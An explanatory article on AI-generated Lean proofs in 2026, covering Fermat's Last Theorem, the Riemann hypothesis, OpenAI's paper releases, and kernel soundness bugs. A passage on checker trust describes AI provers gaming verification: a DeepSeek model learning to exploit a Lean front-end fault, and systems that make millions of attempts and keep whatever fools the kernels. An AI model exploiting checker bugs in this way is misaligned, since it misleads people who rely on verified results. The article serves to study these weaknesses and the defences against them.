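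3. Wiles's argument, which he completed with Richard Taylor, shows that the curve is modular. This means that a highly symmetric function, a modular form, encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has modulo each prime.
4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet replaces this modular form with a much simpler one, of "level 2", that has the same mod p representation.
5. No suitable modular form of level 2 exists, so neither does the counterexample.

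Steps 2 to 4 rest on deep theorems, which the agents proved only in the special cases that the argument needs.

Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after the team switched to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, describes it as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Each statement has its own card, and an agent can prove it by assuming the statements on the cards below, as in a sketch with `sorry`. The proof of the top card, for example, needs only the statements of the five steps described earlier.

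The platform stores statements and proofs in separate files, so Lean has less code to compile. Each card also has a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse existing results. The agents wrote the cards, reviewed one another's statements and proved them. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line goal. People did sometimes set priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. The agents also adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects.

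The reviews mainly saved time, since an agent could have spent hours trying to prove a false statement. About an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to a lemma that a reviewer had approved. The reviewer had canceled a number r from both sides of an equation. This is not allowed for these objects because multiplying different points by r can give the same point, much as doubling 3 and doubling 9 on a clock both give 6. The reviewer checked the objection, found its own mistake and decided to post a correction.

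The agents tended to overestimate how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step that one agent had expected to take weeks took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. The agents closed the last open card at 10 p.m. on August 17. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. The agents ran on an internal general-purpose model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and produced about six billion tokens of output.

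### Checking 13 million lines

When Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, nobody had yet checked the proof from end to end. The platform had compiled each card separately, against only the statements of the cards below it. These separate checks could miss a circular argument, in which two cards each rely on the other. One agent warned the team that evening not to call the theorem formalized until an independent check had finished.

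The team recompiled every card outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built the whole tree as one Lean project. That build confirmed that the theorem depends only on the three standard axioms, and derived Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. A tool called comparator compared the proved statement with a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and replayed the proof through the kernel. Nanoda, an independent implementation of the kernel in another programming language, also accepted the proof.

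Anthropic also asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem. Buzzard writes on his blog, Xena, that he tried to compile the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, but his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled. A full build on a machine of this size takes nearly six hours, so most mathematicians cannot repeat the check on their own computers.

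### What a formal proof adds to a known theorem

Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the run, as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports, though he considers it very informative about what formalization can now do.

Wiles first presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair, partly with Taylor's help. Formalizing the proof in Lean would also have exposed the gap. If formalizing a new proof takes days, it can become part of normal refereeing. Buzzard expects such tools to find errors in published mathematics and to make AI-written proofs, which people now check with great effort, much easier to verify.

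The proof also contains Lean versions of many objects that Mathlib lacked, including modular curves and Hecke algebras. How useful these are to others is less clear. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what might keep its proof out of Mathlib, and Claude gave a long list:

- The major theorems are restricted versions, whereas Mathlib wants general ones.
- About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
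- Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the 29,511 main proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs.
- The published files have no comments to explain the mathematics.

Buzzard is more favorable and thinks the project shows that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough to build on, since this one has many layers that depend on each other. Both views can be right, because the layers work well together in one version of Lean but break easily when that version changes.

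Claude's proof is complete, whereas the Imperial project is building a library that people can read and maintain. The project is funded from October 2024 to September 2029 and aims in that period to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known by the late 1980s, which it assumes for now. People review every change and move the general parts into Mathlib as they go.

Fermat's Last Theorem was the last unformalized entry on a well-known list of 100 theorems that people use to track progress in formalization. *Formalizing 100 Theorems* now lists all 100 as formalized.

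### Other large translations

The Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years to formalize, by Hales's estimate. Comparing that with 11 days exaggerates the difference, because the 11 days are elapsed time rather than labor. If 36 agents had worked around the clock for 11 days, they would have put in about 9,500 hours, or roughly five work-years. They also had all of Mathlib to start from. Even so, the project took less than two weeks, when people had expected it to take years.

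Smaller formalization projects no longer need a company's resources. Anthropic researchers needed three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Axiom Math formalized an even longer argument, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem is that each one either belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. *The Enormous Theorem* (Scientific American, 1985) puts the original proof at 15,000 pages.

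The classification of finite simple groups is harder to certify than Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line. Stating the classification takes around 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena, and Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups. The definitions come from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof is good evidence against some errors, such as a faulty definition that left a sporadic group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof could exist. A definition that let in an extra group would be harder to detect this way.

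### New theorems, with and without Lean

Formalizing old proofs was a small part of what AI did in mathematics in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. That figure covers all AI mathematics, and much of that work started in prose.

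In May 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number grows only barely faster than n, so that for large n it stays below n^1.01, n^1.001 and so on for every exponent above 1. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof, so the initial check was done by people rather than by Lean's kernel.

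By August, OpenAI was publishing Lean proofs alongside its results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release of ten results, each with a Lean proof, on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade. The papers ran to 249 pages, and the computing cost about $2,000 in total.

The next release was far larger. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This time, only some of the proofs came with Lean code. The company promised to add more formalizations as it obtained them, so in at least those cases the prose proof came first.

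The exact share of papers with Lean code is uncertain. Xena gives it as around 45%, which would be about 325 papers, but also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40% if each had its own paper. The two figures may count different things or date from different stages of a growing collection. There are also fewer results than papers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 results by Quanta Magazine, which found that most came from a single prompt.

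OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. We can infer little from this about how much the Lean code helps, because between 55% and 60% of the papers had none, and an error in a paper chosen at random would more likely than not have been in one of those. The Lean code is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because in about 38 cases it does not state the paper's main theorem, and for many papers nobody had yet run all the tests that Buzzard recommends.

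The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in early November, and the proof has been checked in Lean and read by people. The conjecture concerns polynomials in many variables, where each variable is either 0 or 1. If such a polynomial has low degree, stays between 0 and 1 and is not nearly constant, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on its value. This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree of at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads its input. An ordinary computer can therefore estimate this probability for most inputs by reading the influential variables one after another, without exponentially more reads than the quantum algorithm.

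The company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote that experts had gone through the proof and understood it. One cannot tell from the certificate whether the system found the argument in prose or in Lean.

In practice, a system may move between the two. Anthropic reports that it formalized many of its recent results while finding the proofs. Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical experiments. Lean can then contribute to a discovery without a formal search for the whole theorem.

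### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to nearly all complex numbers s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt still raised the proven lower bound on the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros with real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of these zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts worked through that proof, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the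 Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) contrasts with other recent AI proofs.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full conjecture. He had found it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his letter, which describes a search guided by mathematical ideas. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and led Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then did much of the rest.

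The argument is modeled on Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related theorem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's proof uses functions with repeated zeros, which can be detected by differentiating. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the new proof instead uses a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million.

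Alpöge and Claude probably began the Lean version before they had finished working out the arguments, although Alpöge's statement that they "also formalized the arguments" suggests that the ideas came first. His timeline ends on November 16, four days before the release, and the shorter Fermat proof took 11 days to write. If the argument was discovered on November 16, Claude must either have written the Lean much faster than before or have started before that date.

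Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code without an ordinary paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish them.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matches Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, including the official kernel, accepted the proof. One checker, con-leche, had only just been written by Joachim Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

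Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, made public the same day, is a human attempt that also aims to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, and Masullo himself says that it is far from ready. Because the draft is in prose, those readers had to look for mistakes, and finding none would not have settled whether the argument was right. The checkers confirmed that Alpöge's proof was correct in a day, but mathematicians had yet to work out why the argument succeeds. Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years.

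## When a passing check misleads: kernel errors and wrong statements

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through unusually thorough tests. Eight days before it came out, Buzzard had recommended tests of this kind on Xena. He argues that "checked in Lean" tells us something about AI-written code only after someone has answered four questions, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes word for word:

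| Question | What can go wrong | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal statement? | A valid proof proves something else. | A person reads the statement and the definitions behind it. |
| Does the code compile? | Nobody but its developers has run it. | Build it on a large enough computer. |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | The proof uses an extra axiom or proves a slightly different theorem. | Compare it with a separate copy of the statement and list the axioms. |
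| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | The kernel accepts a false theorem. | Run other kernels. |

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It counts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. The label has little to do with intent, since training rewards a prover for whatever the checker accepts. DeepSeek's small model had already learned through such training to exploit a fault in Lean's front end.

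### An axiom too many

The tool comparator, listed on Lean's package index Reservoir, tests whether code proves the theorem as stated. The user supplies a challenge file with the statement, a solution file with the proof, and a list of the axioms that the proof may use, normally the three standard ones. Comparator can also run the proof through the independent kernel nanoda. A person then has to read only the challenge file and the definitions it uses, even if the solution has millions of lines.

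A bug from the summer of 2026 shows why the list of axioms is an important part of this test. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short piece of Lean code that seems to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and gets the editor's check marks. Lean can speed up a calculation by running compiled code instead of working through it inside the logic. For one string operation, the two methods gave different answers, so Lean could prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

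The kernel worked correctly here. It relied on the compiled code because the proof assumed that the code's result was right. This assumption appears as a fourth axiom in the list of axioms the proof uses, so Comparator would reject the proof. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the most dangerous part about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later.

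### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

A soundness bug is an error in the kernel that lets it accept a false theorem. Such a bug is more serious because the proof may use only the standard axioms. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that he had produced with AI assistance. It exploited a soundness bug and appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture.

The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is nearly a century old, and extensive computer searches have found no exception. A real disproof would show that some starting number leads to a different loop or to a sequence that grows forever.

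Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), they did so because each program had its own unrelated bug.

The official kernel's bug concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The definition is nested if it refers to itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition in a simpler form. In certain unusual cases, the rewriting removed part of the original before the kernel had checked it, so the kernel could accept a definition containing an invalid expression.

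Ordinary use of Lean could not trigger this, because Lean's front end checks the same part and catches the error. But Lean lets users write programs that send definitions directly to the kernel, bypassing the front end.

Nanoda inspected the part that the official kernel skipped, but it lacked a different check that would have caught the hidden expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported this gap, and a fix came out a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

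It seems unlikely that one proof would fit two unrelated gaps by accident. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs came to light in the same month because models had just become strong enough to find them.

A second checker adds less protection against AI-written proofs than against honest mistakes. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one in a thousand faulty proofs, independently. A faulty proof that someone writes by accident then gets past both about one time in a million. But a system that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever passes is likely to find a faulty proof that both accept.

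Three days after Kumar published his file, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that should have no proof. The argument therefore didn't depend on the Collatz conjecture. Anything follows from `False`, so the same trick could have "proved" the conjecture as easily as its negation. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and soon released corrected versions.

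Some users suggested preventing programs from sending definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because a determined attacker could instead alter Lean's compiled files or the computer's memory. He argues that the front end is not meant to be trusted, so the kernel itself has to reject every bad definition.

### Is Lean's kernel too large?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, blames the design of Lean's kernel, which has complicated rules for inductive types built in. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) contrasts this with proof assistants such as HOL Light, whose kernel contains only a few basic principles. The developers of those systems constructed inductive types and recursive functions from these principles, which was tedious. A mistake in the construction cannot make the system inconsistent, because the construction lies outside the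 kernel. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

He also doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble, and compares using one to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He knew of no case where one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case nanoda "was also fooled".

Paulson's objection to independent checkers became much weaker two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel for more errors, using an AI system that specializes in cybersecurity. The system found several, and according to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. The developers fixed these bugs as well. Paulson's point about size still holds, because a smaller kernel gives a human or AI attacker less code to search.

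### Several kernels, one of them proved consistent

Lean's developers have kept the built-in rules, although one of them is working on simpler kernels. Their main response was to add more kernels and prove some of them correct. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced on October 15 that version 4.35.0 of Lean includes four kernels besides the official one:

| Kernel | Language | Origin | Evidence that it works |
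|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Rust | Written independently by Chris Bailey | Caught the additional errors that Selsam's search found |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Correctness proof unfinished in October 2026 |
| con-leche | Lean | Written by Claude under Breitner's close supervision | Formal proof that it is consistent |
| con-ron | Rust | AI translation of con-leche | Formal proof that it follows con-leche's algorithm |

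One command exports a project and runs all of them in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the computer. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied the kernel's treatment of inductive types. Its correctness proof did not yet cover those types. De Moura says that anyone finishing that part of the proof would have found the bug, which is a good argument for proving kernels correct.

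For con-leche, Claude also wrote the consistency proof. It shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of mathematical objects in which all the accepted theorems are true. `False` is not true in any model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof". Con-leche still checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

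The guarantee depends on a set theory slightly stronger than the standard one. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) recalls that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if adding infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" to the standard axioms of set theory creates no contradiction. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. The paper then proves that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean exactly if it is provable in this stronger set theory. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so a correct Lean proof of it would be as trustworthy as a proof in that set theory.

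An error in the official kernel could still, in principle, have let through a faulty proof of con-leche's consistency, because that kernel checked the proof. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and on the code that runs compiled programs, including its arithmetic with very large numbers. Con-ron guards against faults there, because Rust's compiler is unlikely to contain the same ones. To pass every kernel, a faulty proof would now have to exploit errors in several different programs at once.

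Proof size is a more practical problem. Several kernels checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem already has more than 50 million lines, and some Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current method of exporting a whole project and rechecking it from the beginning will not work at that scale. The developers plan more compact exports and want to recheck only what has changed.

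### Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed

Even a perfect kernel checks only the formal statement it receives. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With different letters, it reads:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Consider a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in which xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ for all natural numbers x, y, z and n with n > 2. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ and 0³ + 5³ = 5³ are both counterexamples. A faithful statement must also require x, y and z to be nonzero.

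Leaving out a needed condition would do little harm to someone trying to prove the theorem, because a false statement has no proof. It would be dangerous for someone trying to refute it. If the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem had this mistake, a few words of Lean would disprove it, and every kernel would rightly accept the disproof. Adding a condition that doesn't belong has the opposite effect, since it makes a theorem easier to prove and harder to refute. Which errors matter therefore depends on whether the AI system claims a proof or a counterexample.

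Anyone who knows Lean can spot the missing condition, because the statement is one line long and uses only familiar notions. Other statements rest on long chains of definitions. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, including about 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what the theorem means.

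Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases in OpenAI's October release. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the principal theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard still finds impressive. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the full conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did. Buzzard thinks the company published while some formalizations were still incomplete.

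In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 definitions and theorems. Lean users who examined the results soon found problems. Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any that had been translated accurately. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry book and found that the system had apparently succeeded only with material that Mathlib already contained. Meta had relied mostly on other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

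### Navier–Stokes: what the Lean proof leaves unchecked

A Lean file can also state the right theorem but prove it by a different argument from the one in the accompanying paper. This is the subject of a dispute about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth has been one of the Clay Millennium Prize Problems since 2000. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite after a finite time, when an external force acts on the fluid. The company published a paper and a Lean formalization, and Scientific American reported that the proof's certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

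Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, object that this applies to the theorem but not to the written proof. They illustrate the difference with a school-level example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

GPT-6 Astra was asked to translate into Lean a wrong proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is incorrect because p(0) is 1 and this product is −1 at x = 0. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, although the argument it was meant to translate was wrong.

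A translator usually keeps revising its Lean code until the code compiles. If the written proof has a gap, the quickest way to get the code to compile may be to use a different argument. Lean then confirms the theorem without showing that the original proof failed.

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's Lean code departs from its paper:

| Step in the paper | What the paper claims | What the Lean code proves |
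|---|---|---|
| Equation 8.19 | To control m derivatives of the solution of a certain equation, it is enough to control m + 4 derivatives of the input. | The same, but with m + 5 derivatives of the input |
| Equation 10.19 | A bound on a pressure term that depends only on the size of the difference between two flows | A different bound, which also depends on how steeply that difference varies |

One can follow the mismatch in equation 8.19 by counting powers. The input is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and |k| measures how rapidly a wave oscillates. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives by about |k|ᵐ. If m + 4 derivatives of the input are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. The terms in the result are then at most about

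(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺¹ / (1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/(1 + |k|)³.

In two dimensions the sum of these terms is finite because any power greater than 2 is enough, so the paper's claim is correct. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets a fourth power. The resulting estimate is weaker but was still good enough for the final theorem.

Equation 10.19 is part of a proof that a certain flow problem has only one solution. The proof assumes two solutions and shows that their difference is zero. The paper cites a known theorem about the operation that recovers pressure from velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a special case that is much easier to prove from scratch, but this requires the extra term for steepness. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than at almost every moment, as in the paper.

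Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they say they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is right. They argue only that Lean hasn't checked that proof, so it needs the same peer review as any other. This is compatible with OpenAI's description of the code as formalizing the "results" in its papers, which doesn't imply that the code faithfully reproduces every step.

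The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's methods elsewhere. Anyone who cites the estimate with m + 4 derivatives relies on the written argument, since the closest Lean theorem is weaker. Readers who study the paper to learn why the theorem holds also rely on the written argument.

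DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, make a broader complaint about the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and generalizing its proof. They now say that mass-produced papers will overwhelm the limited human attention that process depends on. Lean weakens this argument on whether a theorem is true, because a formal proof needs much less of that attention. But Lean doesn't help much with understanding, and a paper whose proof differs from the Lean version still has to compete for readers.

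Comparing a paper with its Lean code is slow, but AI can help. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes, and they then checked the details by hand. They also expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, a version of Navier–Stokes without friction, though they have not examined it closely.

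### Can a program always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can guarantee faithful translation in every case. A textbook might give a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and define n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number n, r does not exist because there is no smallest exception.

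Lean can hide this problem. The equation x + y = n always has a solution, x = n and y = 0, so the textbook's n is undefined. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a translation that uses this function sets n = 0 and r = 1 without warning. Lean then accepts the proof of a true statement about a number that the textbook failed to define.

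To translate such passages faithfully, a program would have to know whether n exists. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem implies that no program can decide this for every polynomial equation, not even a program that could tell whether any other program ever stops.

The theorem is correct, but it gives little indication of how often translators will fail in practice. Similarly, no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, yet AI systems have proved many important theorems. Authors usually show that an object exists before they use it. If they do not, a careful translator can leave the existence of n as an unproved claim and report that it is stuck. The errors in Meta's textbooks are better evidence that faithful translation was still unreliable in 2026, because they occurred in ordinary mathematics.

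### The Connes rigidity conjecture

The physicist J. L. Nielsen's objection to another OpenAI result is more serious, since he says that the theorem itself is wrong. It concerns groups, which are collections of operations, such as symmetries, that one can combine and undo. From any group one can construct a larger object, its von Neumann algebra, and different groups sometimes produce the same one. Alain Connes conjectured around 1980 that this never happens if the groups have two properties:

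- ICC: the group is infinite, and every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements hgh⁻¹ for h in the group.
- Property (T): roughly, if the group acts on a space of vectors and barely moves some of them, then it leaves some nonzero vector exactly where it is.

MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* describes OpenAI's counterexample as an infinite list of different groups with both properties that all produce the same algebra. The counterexample was one of the ten results that the company published with Lean proofs in August 2026, and its code is about 37,000 lines long.

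Nielsen, of the University of Kansas, responded within a day. In his abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, he calls the disproof invalid and says that the conjecture remains open. According to *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, an article by 梦晨 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Nielsen traced the construction through the whole file and matched each mathematical object to its place in the code. He concluded that one of the groups has neither property.

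His argument about ICC turns on central elements, those that commute with every element of the group. If g is central, then hgh⁻¹ = g for every h, so g has only one conjugate. A group with a central element other than the identity is therefore not ICC. Nielsen says that the lemmas in OpenAI's code concern a transformed version of the construction, and that they do not directly cover the central elements of the original group. He offers three possible explanations:

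1. The Lean definition of property (T) does not match the real one.
2. The code proves the properties for part of the group and then credits them to all of it.
3. The group in the code is not the one in OpenAI's written description.

Nielsen wrote up both objections in Lean, and they compile without errors. Two correct Lean proofs about the same thing cannot contradict each other. If he had proved that the exact group in OpenAI's file is not ICC, using the same definition, anyone could combine his proof with OpenAI's to derive `False`. That would mean there is another soundness bug, which is not among his explanations. His theorem is more likely about the group as he reconstructed it.

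His second explanation is also incomplete, because the kernel does not accept a lemma about part of a group as a proof about the whole group. If the only problem is that the group in the code differs from the written description, the counterexample may still be valid, and only the description needs correcting. The disproof fails if a definition in the final theorem is wrong. Such an error is more likely in the definition of property (T) than in that of ICC, which takes only a line or two, but the definition of the algebra matters just as much.

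Nielsen did not establish from the code whether another of the groups is ICC, and he acknowledges that OpenAI's lemmas may well prove that it is. He thinks the answer makes no difference, because the counterexample needs every group to have both properties.

MathWorld treats the conjecture as disproved, though its entry isn't a reply to Nielsen. His objection, as reported, doesn't identify a faulty definition in the code, so it gives little reason to reject the Lean proof. To settle the matter, a specialist would have to compare the definitions used in the final theorem with the standard ones. That would mean reading far less than the full 37,000 lines.

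## What the cases have in common, and how much formal checking contributed

In every case, a neural network proposed a proof, and Lean, another program or a person decided whether to accept it. The systems differ in how specialized the network was, how much computing it used and what passed the check. The table compares nine of them, including one that wrote only prose. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes training Nvidia's open model Nemotron to write and grade proofs without Lean. The model scored 30 points at the 2026 olympiad, one more than gold required.

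| System | Training | Scope of the network | Compute or cost | Who wrote the formal statement | Who chose the problem | What passed a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 olympiad | Text, code, Mathlib and its own proofs | Lean only | 180,000 TPU days of training, then 2–3 days per problem | Experts | IMO | Lean proofs |
| Aristotle, 2025 olympiad | Its own searches in Lean | Lean and informal plans | Not public | People | IMO | Lean proofs and one geometry proof |
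| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Qwen3, then proofs checked in Lean | Lean | Up to 184 attempts per Putnam problem | PutnamBench team | Putnam committee | Lean proofs |
| Aleph | General models such as GPT-5.2 | General | $74 per Putnam problem | PutnamBench team, with 28 corrections | Putnam committee | Lean proofs |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus AlphaProof | General, with a Lean specialist | A few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem | Volunteers | Erdős and collaborators | Lean proofs |
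| Claude, Fermat's Last Theorem | Not public | General | 6 billion output tokens | Mathlib contributors | Anthropic | Lean proof of a known theorem |
| Claude with Alpöge, Riemann hypothesis | Not public | General | Not public | Mathlib contributors | Alpöge, at Anthropic | Lean proof of a new theorem |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | Not public | Internal research model | 130 billion output tokens | OpenAI | OpenAI, from the Clay list | The theorem, but not the paper's argument |
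| Nemotron, 2026 olympiad | Prose proofs that language models wrote and graded | General, then specialized in proofs | 4,800 GPU-hours | Nobody | IMO | Prose proofs, read by official graders |

People posed the problem in every case, and for the older systems they also wrote the formal statement. The networks became more general over time. AlphaProof could write only Lean, while the Fermat and Riemann proofs came from general models.

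### Where a system can use a checker

A system can use Lean to reward correct proofs during training, to reject or correct attempts during a search, and to certify the finished proof. It can do any one of these without the others.

| System | Reward in training | Check during search | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
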